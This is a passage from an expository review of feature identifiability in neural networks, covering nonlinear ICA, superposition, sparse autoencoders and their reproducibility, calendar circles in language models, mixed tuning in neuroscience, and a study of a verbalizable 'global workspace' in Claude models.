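The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an error of zero, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the error is 1. The objective is therefore nonconvex, because in a convex one the error halfway between two perfect solutions would also be zero. Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent that started there would never move.

The slope for w₁ is −2w₂(1 − w₁w₂). It contains w₂, so what the hidden layer learns next depends on what the output layer has learned so far, and vice versa. With more layers, each slope depends on the weights of all the other layers.

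PCA's objective is nonconvex too, since flipping a component's sign gives an equally good solution. But every point where learning can stall is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so mathematicians can list these points and identify the best one. Nobody has such a list for a classifier with many rectifying units.

Simon and colleagues describe two kinds of network whose training researchers can solve. One has several layers but no nonlinear step. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, such a network learns the separate components of the relation between inputs and outputs independently. In a two-layer network, a component with the correct strength *s* and the current strength *u* grows at the rate

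du/dt = 2u(s − u)

in suitable units of time. If two components start at 0.01, one with a correct strength of 4 is half learned at time 0.75, and one with a correct strength of 1 at time 2.30. The network therefore learns strong components well before weak ones. But it can compute only weighted sums of the pixels, which excludes most of the features in image classifiers.

The other solvable kind keeps the nonlinear step but replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide layers whose starting weights have a certain scale. Researchers can then calculate the final outputs, but the activity of the hidden units hardly changes during training, so there are no learned features to explain. Simon and colleagues mention special cases that avoid both limitations, such as the networks for clock arithmetic, but no general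 framework covers them.

### Different features behind the same outputs

Even a complete list of perfect solutions would leave the features open. Suppose a network has to output the absolute value |x| for inputs between −1 and 1. Two hidden units are enough, and there are several ways to use them:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

|x| = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1

The network in the upper line has a unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The network in the lower line has no unit for negative inputs, and one of its units is active for every input above −1. A training objective that depends only on the outputs has the same value for both networks.

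Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. They give a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. Heads comes up 69% of the time whether μ = 1 and σ = 2 or μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of tosses would distinguish the two settings.

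Linear ICA is identifiable apart from the order and scale of the sources. Nonlinear ICA replaces the mixing matrix with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function:

x = f(s)

A nonlinear mixture of independent sources seems a natural model for photographs, in which an object's position and lighting affect the pixels in complicated ways. But in 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that, without further assumptions, the problem of recovering the sources has infinitely many solutions. They generalised a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois had published in the early 1950s.

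The construction works like a growth chart. A child's height depends on age, but the child's percentile among children of the same age does not. For any two variables, one can keep x₁ and replace x₂ with its percentile among cases that have the same x₁:

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Whatever the value of x₁, *z* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent.

Suppose that the true sources are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the observed variables are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. When x₁ is 1 or less, s₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and x₁, so its percentile is

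z = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

Here x₁ is the sum of the sources, and *z* is the share of that sum that s₂ contributes. For example, the sources (0.3, 0.1) give x₁ = 0.4 and *z* = 0.25, and the sources (0.6, 0.2) give x₁ = 0.8 and the same *z*. The two variables are independent even though each depends on both sources. Linear ICA would rule out *z* because it is not a weighted sum of the data, but nonlinear ICA does not have that restriction. Starting from any other mixture in place of x₁ gives another false solution.

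Knowing the distribution of each source doesn't help either. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a construction that mixes the sources but leaves these distributions unchanged. It replaces each source value with the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotates the result and converts it back. For example, if two sources are uniform between 0 and 1, the values (0.84, 0.50) become (1, 0), a rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). The new sources are again independent and uniform, but each is a mixture of the old ones. The construction works because a nonlinear function can make any source Gaussian, and the data don't determine the rotation of Gaussian sources, as in linear ICA.

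Disentanglement means training a network to give each factor of variation in the data, such as an object's size or colour, its own unit. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with existing methods. The methods enforced the properties that their objectives reward, but without labels the researchers could not tell which models had separated the factors well. Models that separated the factors better also did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

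### Extra information about the sources

The impossibility results assume separate observations about which nothing else is known. Time, labels or pairs of related observations can remove the ambiguity. The method in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) requires an observed auxiliary variable *u*, such as the time of a recording. For each value of *u*, the sources must be independent of one another, and their distributions must change enough as *u* changes.

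Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this works. Suppose that a recording has several segments and that the variances of two Gaussian sources, with mean zero, differ between segments. The probability density of an observation is the density of its sources times a factor for how much the mixing function stretches space at that point. The mixing is the same in every segment, so this factor cancels when one compares segment τ with segment 0:

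log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = constant − ½ Σ_i (1/σ²_τi − 1/σ²_0i) s_i²

If both variances are 1 in segment 0 and only the variance of s₁ falls to ½ in segment 1, the right-hand side is −½s₁² plus a constant. If both variances are ½ in segment 2, it is −½(s₁² + s₂²) plus a constant. The three segments are therefore enough to recover s₁² and s₂², however complicated the mixing. If the variances are unknown, the comparison gives only weighted sums of the squares, which linear ICA can separate if the sources are also independent over the whole recording.

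A network can learn such comparisons through classification. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), the network receives some observations paired with their true value of *u* and others paired with a randomly drawn value, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. To do this, it has to estimate how much more likely an observation is at a given *u* than in general.

Time stamps are easy to obtain, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that changing variance is common in natural video and recordings of brain activity. Independence is harder to justify, even within a short segment. For example, when a cloud passes, every object in a film darkens at once, so the brightness of one object helps predict that of another. The original theorem also assumes unlimited data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) addresses this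 limitation.

Gresele and colleagues restrict the mixing function instead. They require small changes in different sources to move the observation in perpendicular directions. For voices in a room, this would mean that the speakers' positions are not tuned to one another or to the microphones. The requirement excludes a large class of false solutions, including Darmois's, but whether it holds is hard to check when the sources are unknown.

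### What contrastive learning and classification can recover

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by rewarding it for giving similar representations to two versions of the same picture and different representations to unrelated pictures. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the network recovers the latent variables (the hidden properties that generated the data) up to a rotation or reflection.

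They assumed that the latent variables *z* are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the probability of a partner z′ for *z* is proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where κ sets how close partners tend to be. With suitable scaling, the best network represents any two pictures so that f(x)·f(x′) equals z·z′. A map of the sphere that preserves all these products can only rotate or reflect it.

Researchers usually make the second picture in a training pair by cropping the first and changing its colours. This can change an object's colour completely but never turns a dog into a cat, so the latent variables of real training pairs don't all vary in the way the proof requires.

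Patrik Reizinger and colleagues obtained a similar result for ordinary classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a version that doesn't require the latent variables to lie on a sphere. They assume that the probability of a label *y* is proportional to exp(w_y·z). The network computes its probabilities in the same form from its last hidden layer *h*, using its own weights u_y. If its probabilities are correct, the log ratio between any two labels must also be correct:

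(u_dog − u_cat)·h = (w_dog − w_cat)·z

With enough labels, these equations make *h* a linear function of *z*, apart from any activity that doesn't affect the output. This holds no matter how complicated the relation between the latent variables and the pixels is.

The layer also needs at least as many units as there are independent combinations of latent variables that affect the labels. With 1,000 categories there are at most 999 such combinations, so AlexNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units, is wide enough. When a layer is too narrow, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation by Zhou and Klindt with eight combinations, a nonlinear network predicted the labels better than a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units, and both were nearly perfect when it had eight or ten.

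The assumption about labels is strict. A pointed ear, for example, would have to raise the odds of "cat" over "dog" by the same factor whatever the rest of the animal looked like. The logarithms of the label probabilities can always serve as latent variables that satisfy the assumption, but a person might not recognise them as properties of the picture.

Recovering the latent variables up to a linear mixture is also a weaker result than ICA provides, because each unit may still combine all of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit encodes only one latent variable if the layer has exactly as many units as latent variables, activity is nonnegative, and training keeps the total activity low for a given variance. Their proof also requires the latent variables to be nonnegative and independent of one another for each label.

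A small calculation shows why these constraints prevent mixing. Suppose two latent variables are independent and exponentially distributed, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and every unit must also have variance 1:

| Unit | Mean activity | Mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 2 |
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 3 |
| (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | 0 | 1 |

Encoding the difference between latent variables would be most efficient, but a difference can be negative. For units whose outputs can't be negative, encoding one variable is more efficient than encoding a sum. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, networks with rectified units slowly learned a one-to-one code between units and latent variables when the data had the assumed form. Networks without rectification did not, and neither did any network trained on data whose latent variables lay on a sphere. For photographs or text, nobody knows how many latent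 variables there are, so an exact match with the number of units would be a coincidence.

### Three features in two units

A layer with fewer units than features can't give every feature a direction at right angles to the others. It can still store them in overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. The simplest case has two units and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

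φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of any two directions is −0.5. A feature of strength 1 therefore adds −0.5 to the projections onto the other two directions. This unwanted contribution is called interference. Replacing negative projections with zero removes some of it:

| True strengths | Activity of the units | Projections | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
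| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes through unchanged. Two equal features each lose half their strength, a weak feature disappears beside a strong one, and three equal features cancel out. This interference matters more when features often occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature is present in half of the inputs.

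*Toy Models of Superposition* found this trade-off in small trained networks. With five features and two units, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When features were rare, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer with 1,000 units, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in size, so a single active feature interferes little with the others.

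Superposition rules out standard ICA, which needs as many units as sources to invert the mixing. In the three-feature example, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activity because the three directions add up to zero, so the activity alone doesn't determine the strengths. But if the strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active at a time, only (1, 1, 0) is possible. Sparseness can therefore replace invertibility, provided that the features are in fact sparse.

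### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are the most common attempt to find such features. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs and record the activity *a* of one layer. The autoencoder then computes a strength for each entry in a long list of directions, and rebuilds the activity from the strengths:

z = max(0, W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Each column of D is one direction in the list, known as the dictionary. W is another matrix of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of learned constants. Starting from random values, gradient descent adjusts all of them to reduce

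‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. The trained autoencoder provides a list of directions and, for any input, the few that are active. A person or a language model then labels each direction by examining the inputs that activate it most.

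Olshausen and Field used nearly the same objective for photographs, but their method searched for the best strengths for every patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in a single step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this step is probably too simple to find the solutions that existing uniqueness theorems describe. For example, with the three directions at 120 degrees and the activity (0.5, 0.87), one weighted sum per feature followed by rectification gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the table, although the correct answer is (1, 1, 0). Other weights would correct this case, but no single set of weights is right for every pair of active features.

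The theorems also require directions that do not overlap too much, and it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders' dictionaries meet this condition. Sparse autoencoders therefore lack the guarantee that Comon proved for linear ICA, although they have a similar purpose.

### Which dictionary entries recur

Uniqueness is not guaranteed, but researchers can check whether repeated training gives the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and reported the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 directions in each dictionary, only 30% of the features recurred. They found the same instability in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders depended more on the random start than those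 with an activity penalty, even when both were equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether a dictionary's entries are canonical, meaning that they form a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Some entries from a large dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first, which broke down an entry for Einstein into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. Large dictionaries are therefore more complete, but their entries may still be divisible.

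The unstable features seem to matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature how likely a similar one would be to appear in another training run. The stable features contributed most of what was needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Most unstable features responded to rare details of spelling or wording, and each had little effect on its own. In a synthetic test, however, groups of unstable features covered the same few dimensions in every run, although their individual directions changed.

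The circle of months in language models shows how this can happen. One dictionary might contain the directions for January, May and September, and another those for March, July and November. Each set covers the whole plane of the circle. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Comparing single features would then show no agreement, even though both dictionaries contain the same structure.

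### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. In 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders, in which each entry has one strength for a given input but a separate direction in each model or layer. In 2025 Harry Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on three image models. At each training step, the autoencoder received one model's activity and had to rebuild the activity of all three from the same strengths. Many of the entries had a recognisable meaning in every model.

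These methods make features directly comparable, but their objectives favour shared features, because they penalise activity and one entry for both models needs less of it than two separate entries. The penalty can also create false differences. Julian Minder and colleagues compared a language model with a version trained further for conversation, and found that the usual penalty made some features look specific to the conversational version when both versions had them. A shared dictionary is therefore good evidence of a common feature only if the feature also passes a check outside the dictionary, such as a test of its effect on each model's outputs.

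### A theory of atomic features

The most optimistic recent result comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a layer's activity is exactly a sum of directions from a set, called a dictionary, with at most *K* directions active for any input, and that the strengths can be recovered from the activity. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of *K* features sufficiently well. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activity with fewer active features per input, and that any dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2*K* of them for some inputs. They call the features of the original dictionary atomic.

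Their intuition is that merging concepts soon becomes inefficient. If a vocabulary had a single word for a tree beside a pavement, a speaker describing a tree on its own would need that word and another one meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" avoid this.

A further theorem shows that if training comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature still contains the most common ones in its training data, and a larger dictionary contains more of them. Features should therefore persist as dictionaries grow, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.

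Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 directions. In dictionaries with 4,096 directions, about 70% of the directions had a match at all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

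Earlier studies had found that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. In the smallest dictionary for one of the embedding models, a feature for the initial letter "a" responded to nearly all the test words beginning with "ab" and "as". In a dictionary with 2,048 directions, the corresponding feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words, because narrower features responded to the rest. The broad feature returned in the largest dictionaries. The splitting disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more active features per input, so it may come from setting that limit too low.

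Nested features create another ambiguity, which larger dictionaries don't remove. If every text about jazz also activates a feature for music, then for any positive number λ

z_m a_m + z_j a_j = (z_m + λz_j) a_m + z_j (a_j − λa_m)

Here a_m and a_j are the directions for music and jazz, and z_m and z_j are their strengths. Both sides of the equation use two features that are active for the same texts, but the two sides use different directions for jazz. The data can therefore determine when a nested feature is active without determining its direction.

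These results don't yet establish that atomic features exist. The proofs assume that features sum exactly to the model's activity, but real autoencoders reconstruct it with some error. The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured persistence. For example, if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary's size guarantees only about twice as many atomic features. PCA is a weak baseline for stability, because its directions become unstable whenever eigenvalues are close together. Frequent topics might also recur across dictionaries even if the model's activity had no basic components.

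The 70% persistence is compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because their dictionaries were much larger, and so contained many more rare features, and they studied a different kind of model. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are mostly rare. Together, the studies suggest that sparse autoencoders find a reproducible core of common features and many others that depend on the training run.

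### No formal definition of a feature

For PCA, a feature is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and for ICA it is an independent source. Features in trained networks have no equivalent definition. Simon and colleagues list finding a formal one among ten open problems for a theory of deep learning. They want a definition that follows from basic principles and lets researchers test four common assumptions: that features are directions, that they are located in particular parts of a network, that only a few matter for any one input, and that complex features are built from simpler ones.

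Theorists of very wide networks say that a network learns features only if training changes its hidden activity for a given input. This criterion is precise and separates networks that learn features from those that keep their initial ones, but it doesn't identify any particular feature.

The number of features in the circle of months depends on how a feature is defined. PCA describes the circle with two directions, a sparse autoencoder might use three or twelve, and nonlinear ICA could use a single variable, the time of year. Requiring that a feature affect the model's behaviour would not determine the number, because changing any of these directions or the single variable could alter what the model predicts about the month. Without an agreed definition, researchers can measure how much of a layer's activity a dictionary reconstructs, but not what share of the layer's features it has found.

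## Which representations remain unidentified

Many learned features have names, but a name can rest on very little evidence. A researcher who calls a unit or direction a "dog feature" may have done any of the following:

- found a label that fits the inputs with the strongest responses
- found a description that predicts all the responses, including the weak ones and the zeros
- worked out the feature's role in the computation, meaning what produces it and what changes when an experimenter alters it
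- derived from the data and the training procedure why the network learned it

A label can fit a unit's strongest responses and still predict its overall activity poorly. Suppose a unit has an activity of 10 for each of 100 dog pictures and 2 for each of 1,000 other pictures. Its 100 strongest responses are all to dogs, but dogs account for only a third of its total activity.

### How far four kinds of feature have been explained

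| Feature | Label | Prediction of all responses | Role | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter in a first layer | Yes | Exact, from the weights | Partly known | For sparse coding and ICA, not for classifiers |
| Curve detector in InceptionV1 | Yes | Good for drawn curves, incomplete for photographs | Largely known | None |
| Hexagonal grid unit | Yes | Good within the training arena | Doubtful | Yes, given the target code |
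| Typical language-model feature | Usually | Seldom good | Sometimes tested | None |

Theorists can sometimes derive why a feature appears before they understand what it does. They can say which target codes produce the hexagonal patterns of grid units, yet some networks path integrate just as well without their grid units. With curve detectors, by contrast, researchers have rebuilt the circuit by hand but cannot derive from ImageNet that a classifier should learn it. Simon and colleagues attribute the lack of derivations to the complexity of training, which involves nonlinear interactions between a great many variables, rather than to opacity.

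Language models have far too many features for anyone to study each one as closely as a curve detector. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of 307,200 units in the older model GPT-2 XL, then predict each unit's activity from the description alone. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jing Huang and colleagues later checked the most confident descriptions and found high error rates and little evidence that the units had the causal role described. Directions from sparse autoencoders are generally easier to describe than single units, but most of their labels also come from the inputs that activate them most.

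### The activity that sparse autoencoders miss

Even a perfect label for every entry in a dictionary would leave some of the network unexplained, because the entries don't add up to the full activity. The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* reproduced at least 65% of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The part a dictionary misses affects the model's predictions. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced a layer's activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million directions, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

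Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied this remainder in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used a single matrix to predict each token's error, e = a − â, from the original activity *a*. This linear prediction recovered about half of the error. A similar prediction of the error's size captured more than 90% of the variation in size.

Features missing from the dictionary would produce errors of the predictable kind. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles and the dictionary contains only the first. For the activity (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). Multiplying the activity by a matrix gives this error.

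The autoencoder can also create errors itself. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, it reconstructs each feature without error when that feature is active alone. When the first two are active together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43). A linear rule that predicts no error for either feature alone must also predict none for their sum, so it fails to predict this error.

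Engels and colleagues found evidence that the two parts of the error differ. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and new autoencoders performed worse when trained on it than on the predictable part. It also shrank little as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to remove it. Yet it harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

The predictable half of the error does not consist only of missing features that a larger dictionary could find, either. A penalty on activity tends to make an autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If every strength is 10% too low, the error is a tenth of the activity, so it can be predicted perfectly from the activity even though no feature is missing.

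### Circles and curves

Some features may also not have the form that a dictionary assumes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and other colleagues defined a multidimensional feature as irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They searched for such features by grouping similar dictionary entries, and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles.

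On such a circle, day *k* of the week has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

On the circle of weekdays, Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto Monday's direction, so that direction alone can't distinguish them. The plane containing the circle can, and adding two days rotates the position by two sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle by changing the position on it while the models answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. The answers changed as expected if the models use it. Together with Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle for months, this result makes calendar circles some of the best-explained features in language models.

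Curves store an ordered variable efficiently when activity is limited. If seven points are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbouring points are 0.33 apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.87 apart, and no point is further from the centre than the ends of the line.

Later studies found more complicated curves. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models represent whole numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods, and use this helix to add. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Each dictionary entry is active along one stretch of the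 curve, much as a place cell is active along one stretch of a track.

A researcher who labelled those entries one by one could label them all correctly without noticing that they describe a single variable. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath (2025) also found, in a mathematical model, that a growing dictionary can use its new entries for ever finer pieces of a curve that appears often, instead of for rarer features. They could give only a preliminary answer on whether real dictionaries do this.

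### Dimensions that only one model has

Volunteers could not interpret most of the least universal dimensions in the 162 vision models. Yet Mahner and colleagues found that these dimensions contribute about as much as shared ones to how similarly a model represents different images. The correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median correlation within single models was 0.08. The unshared dimensions might be noise, artefacts of the method or features that nobody has recognised.

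The unidentified representations might be remnants of the random starting weights that training never removed. Retraining one architecture from many random starts would test this, because remnants should change with the start, while features that the architecture and data produce should return. The representations can't be noise of the kind found in brain recordings, because these networks give the same activity every time they receive the same picture.

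The decomposition could also make shared dimensions appear unshared. It describes every model with 50 nonnegative columns, and two models could divide the same curved structure at different points, as two dictionaries can divide the circle of months. A one-to-one comparison of columns would then miss what the models share. Mahner and colleagues obtained similar main results with between 10 and 200 columns, so those results do not depend on the choice of 50. But ruling out the problem with curved structures would require comparing groups of columns.

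The pictures offer some evidence for unrecognised features. Mahner and colleagues had 12 photographs of each kind of object, so they could calculate how much of a dimension's variance lies between kinds of object and how much within them. If two photographs of dogs have weights of 4 and 3 on a dimension and two of cups have weights of 1 and 0, 90% of the variance is between the kinds. If the dogs have 4 and 0 and the cups 3 and 1, all of it is within them.

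About 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of the dimensions was between kinds of object, while about 71% of the variance in the least universal tenth was within a kind. The least universal dimensions therefore mostly separate photographs of the same kind of object. They might depend on lighting, background or viewpoint, or on a mixture that has no everyday name. The volunteers were looking for a common object or appearance, so they could easily have missed such a property. But dimensions left over from random weights would also be unrelated to object categories, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

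### Neurons with mixed tuning

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with cells that respond to several things at once. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory, many neurons responded to particular combinations of object and task. When the researchers removed each neuron's overall preference for one property, such as the identity of an object, from the data, they could still decode that property from the population's combined activity.

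Mixed tuning also has a use. Let *a* be 1 for one object and 0 for another, and let *b* be 1 for one task and 0 for another. Suppose a downstream neuron should respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* does this, but if a third neuron responds only when both are 1, the downstream neuron can compute

a + b − 2ab

The third neuron's tuning would look untidy if plotted against objects alone or tasks alone. This is because describing the neuron one property at a time leaves out what it contributes, not because it is badly tuned.

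The traditional search for grid, border and head-direction tuning left most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex unclassified. Kiah Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) instead fitted statistical models that allowed any tuning to position, heading and running speed, in any combination. These models described the majority of the neurons, many of which responded to more than one of these variables. The networks that Nayebi and colleagues trained also predict the responses of such neurons well, but a network with thousands of weights can predict a neuron's responses even when no one can say what the neuron encodes.

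*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) recommends abandoning intuitive cell types, partly because image classifiers also contain units with spatial tuning. Most units in the classifier VGG-16 had mixed tuning, and many combined place with direction, as hippocampal neurons often do. These results don't show that the cell types are superfluous in animals, and *eLife*'s editors judged the direct evidence for that conclusion incomplete.

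### Responses that no model predicts

Even in the primary visual cortex, the best-studied area, models do not explain much of the activity. In 2005, Olshausen and Field estimated that neuroscientists could account for about 15% of it. They reasoned that physiologists had properly characterised perhaps 40% of the neurons, and that standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses.

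Predictions have since improved. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) explained about half of the explainable variance in the responses of macaque neurons to natural images, whether they used features from an object classifier or a network fitted directly to the neurons. The mouse model by Ding and colleagues had a median corrected correlation of 0.71, which also corresponds to about half of the variance.

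These models miss the other half of the explainable variance, which is also a repeatable response to the picture. It must come from unidentified visual features, or from known ones that the models combine wrongly.

A neuron's response to the same picture changes from one presentation to the next, and not all of this variation is random. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed that a mouse's running and facial movements predict part of the activity in its visual cortex, even in the dark. A model that receives only pictures can't predict that part, however good its visual features are.

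### Features without a known counterpart

Some network features have no known equivalent in the brain. These include the wide frequency filters that SincNet learns, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, and whatever makes a network's metamers unrecognisable to people. Language models also receive text in fragments and must reassemble the words, a task that a listener's brain doesn't face in the same form.

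No trained network has reproduced the entorhinal neurons that combine a grid with a head direction in the way the standard hand-designed model requires. Place cells also carry information in the timing of their spikes, firing earlier in each successive cycle of a brain rhythm as the animal crosses the cell's preferred spot. An ordinary network unit has one value per time step, so it has no equivalent of this timing.

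When a network feature has no known counterpart in the brain, that is only weak evidence that the two differ, because nobody may have looked with the right stimuli. High-low frequency detectors, for example, had no known biological counterpart until researchers found two-part receptive fields in mice.

### A workspace in language models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examines whether a whole group of directions has a function that neuroscientists ascribe to a whole network of neurons. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small selection of information is available to all of them at once. The paper explains that people can describe, control and deliberately reason with this information. The theory concerns conscious access in this functional sense, and the paper takes no position on whether language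 models have subjective experience.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), researchers at Anthropic started from one property, the ability to put a thought into words. For every layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the layer's activity at token *t*, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activity at the same token or a later one. The matrix J_ℓ contains the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change in h_ℓ(t) on h_final(t′). Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the layer's activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point, whatever the context.

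Gurnee and colleagues call these directions the Jacobian lens. Their J-space consists of activity that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Since the method selects directions by their effect on words, it is no surprise that they influence what the model reports. The more informative tests concern other properties:

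- **Control by instruction.** The model copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" became the top reading in several layers. An instruction to ignore a concept produced a weaker reading of it, but still more than no instruction did.
- **Silent reasoning.** The model answered "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". In 50 questions of this kind, such exchanges succeeded 70% of the time.
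- **Use by many processes.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked worst for number words.
- **Selectivity.** With "Spanish" exchanged for "French", the model named Victor Hugo as an author in the language of a Spanish passage, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

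In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's average activity for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the item the model was thinking of. The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. The outside part's effect disappeared when they also prevented it from influencing the J-space in later layers.

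This is strong evidence that a small part of the activity has a special role in verbal report. But more than 90% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept does something else, and most of that function is unknown. The character count is one exception. Numbers appear in the J-space when the model has to state a line's length, but not when it only has to break lines at the right width. Changing counts in the forties to the sixties altered the stated length from 46 to 65, but the same change did not move the line break in the line-breaking task.

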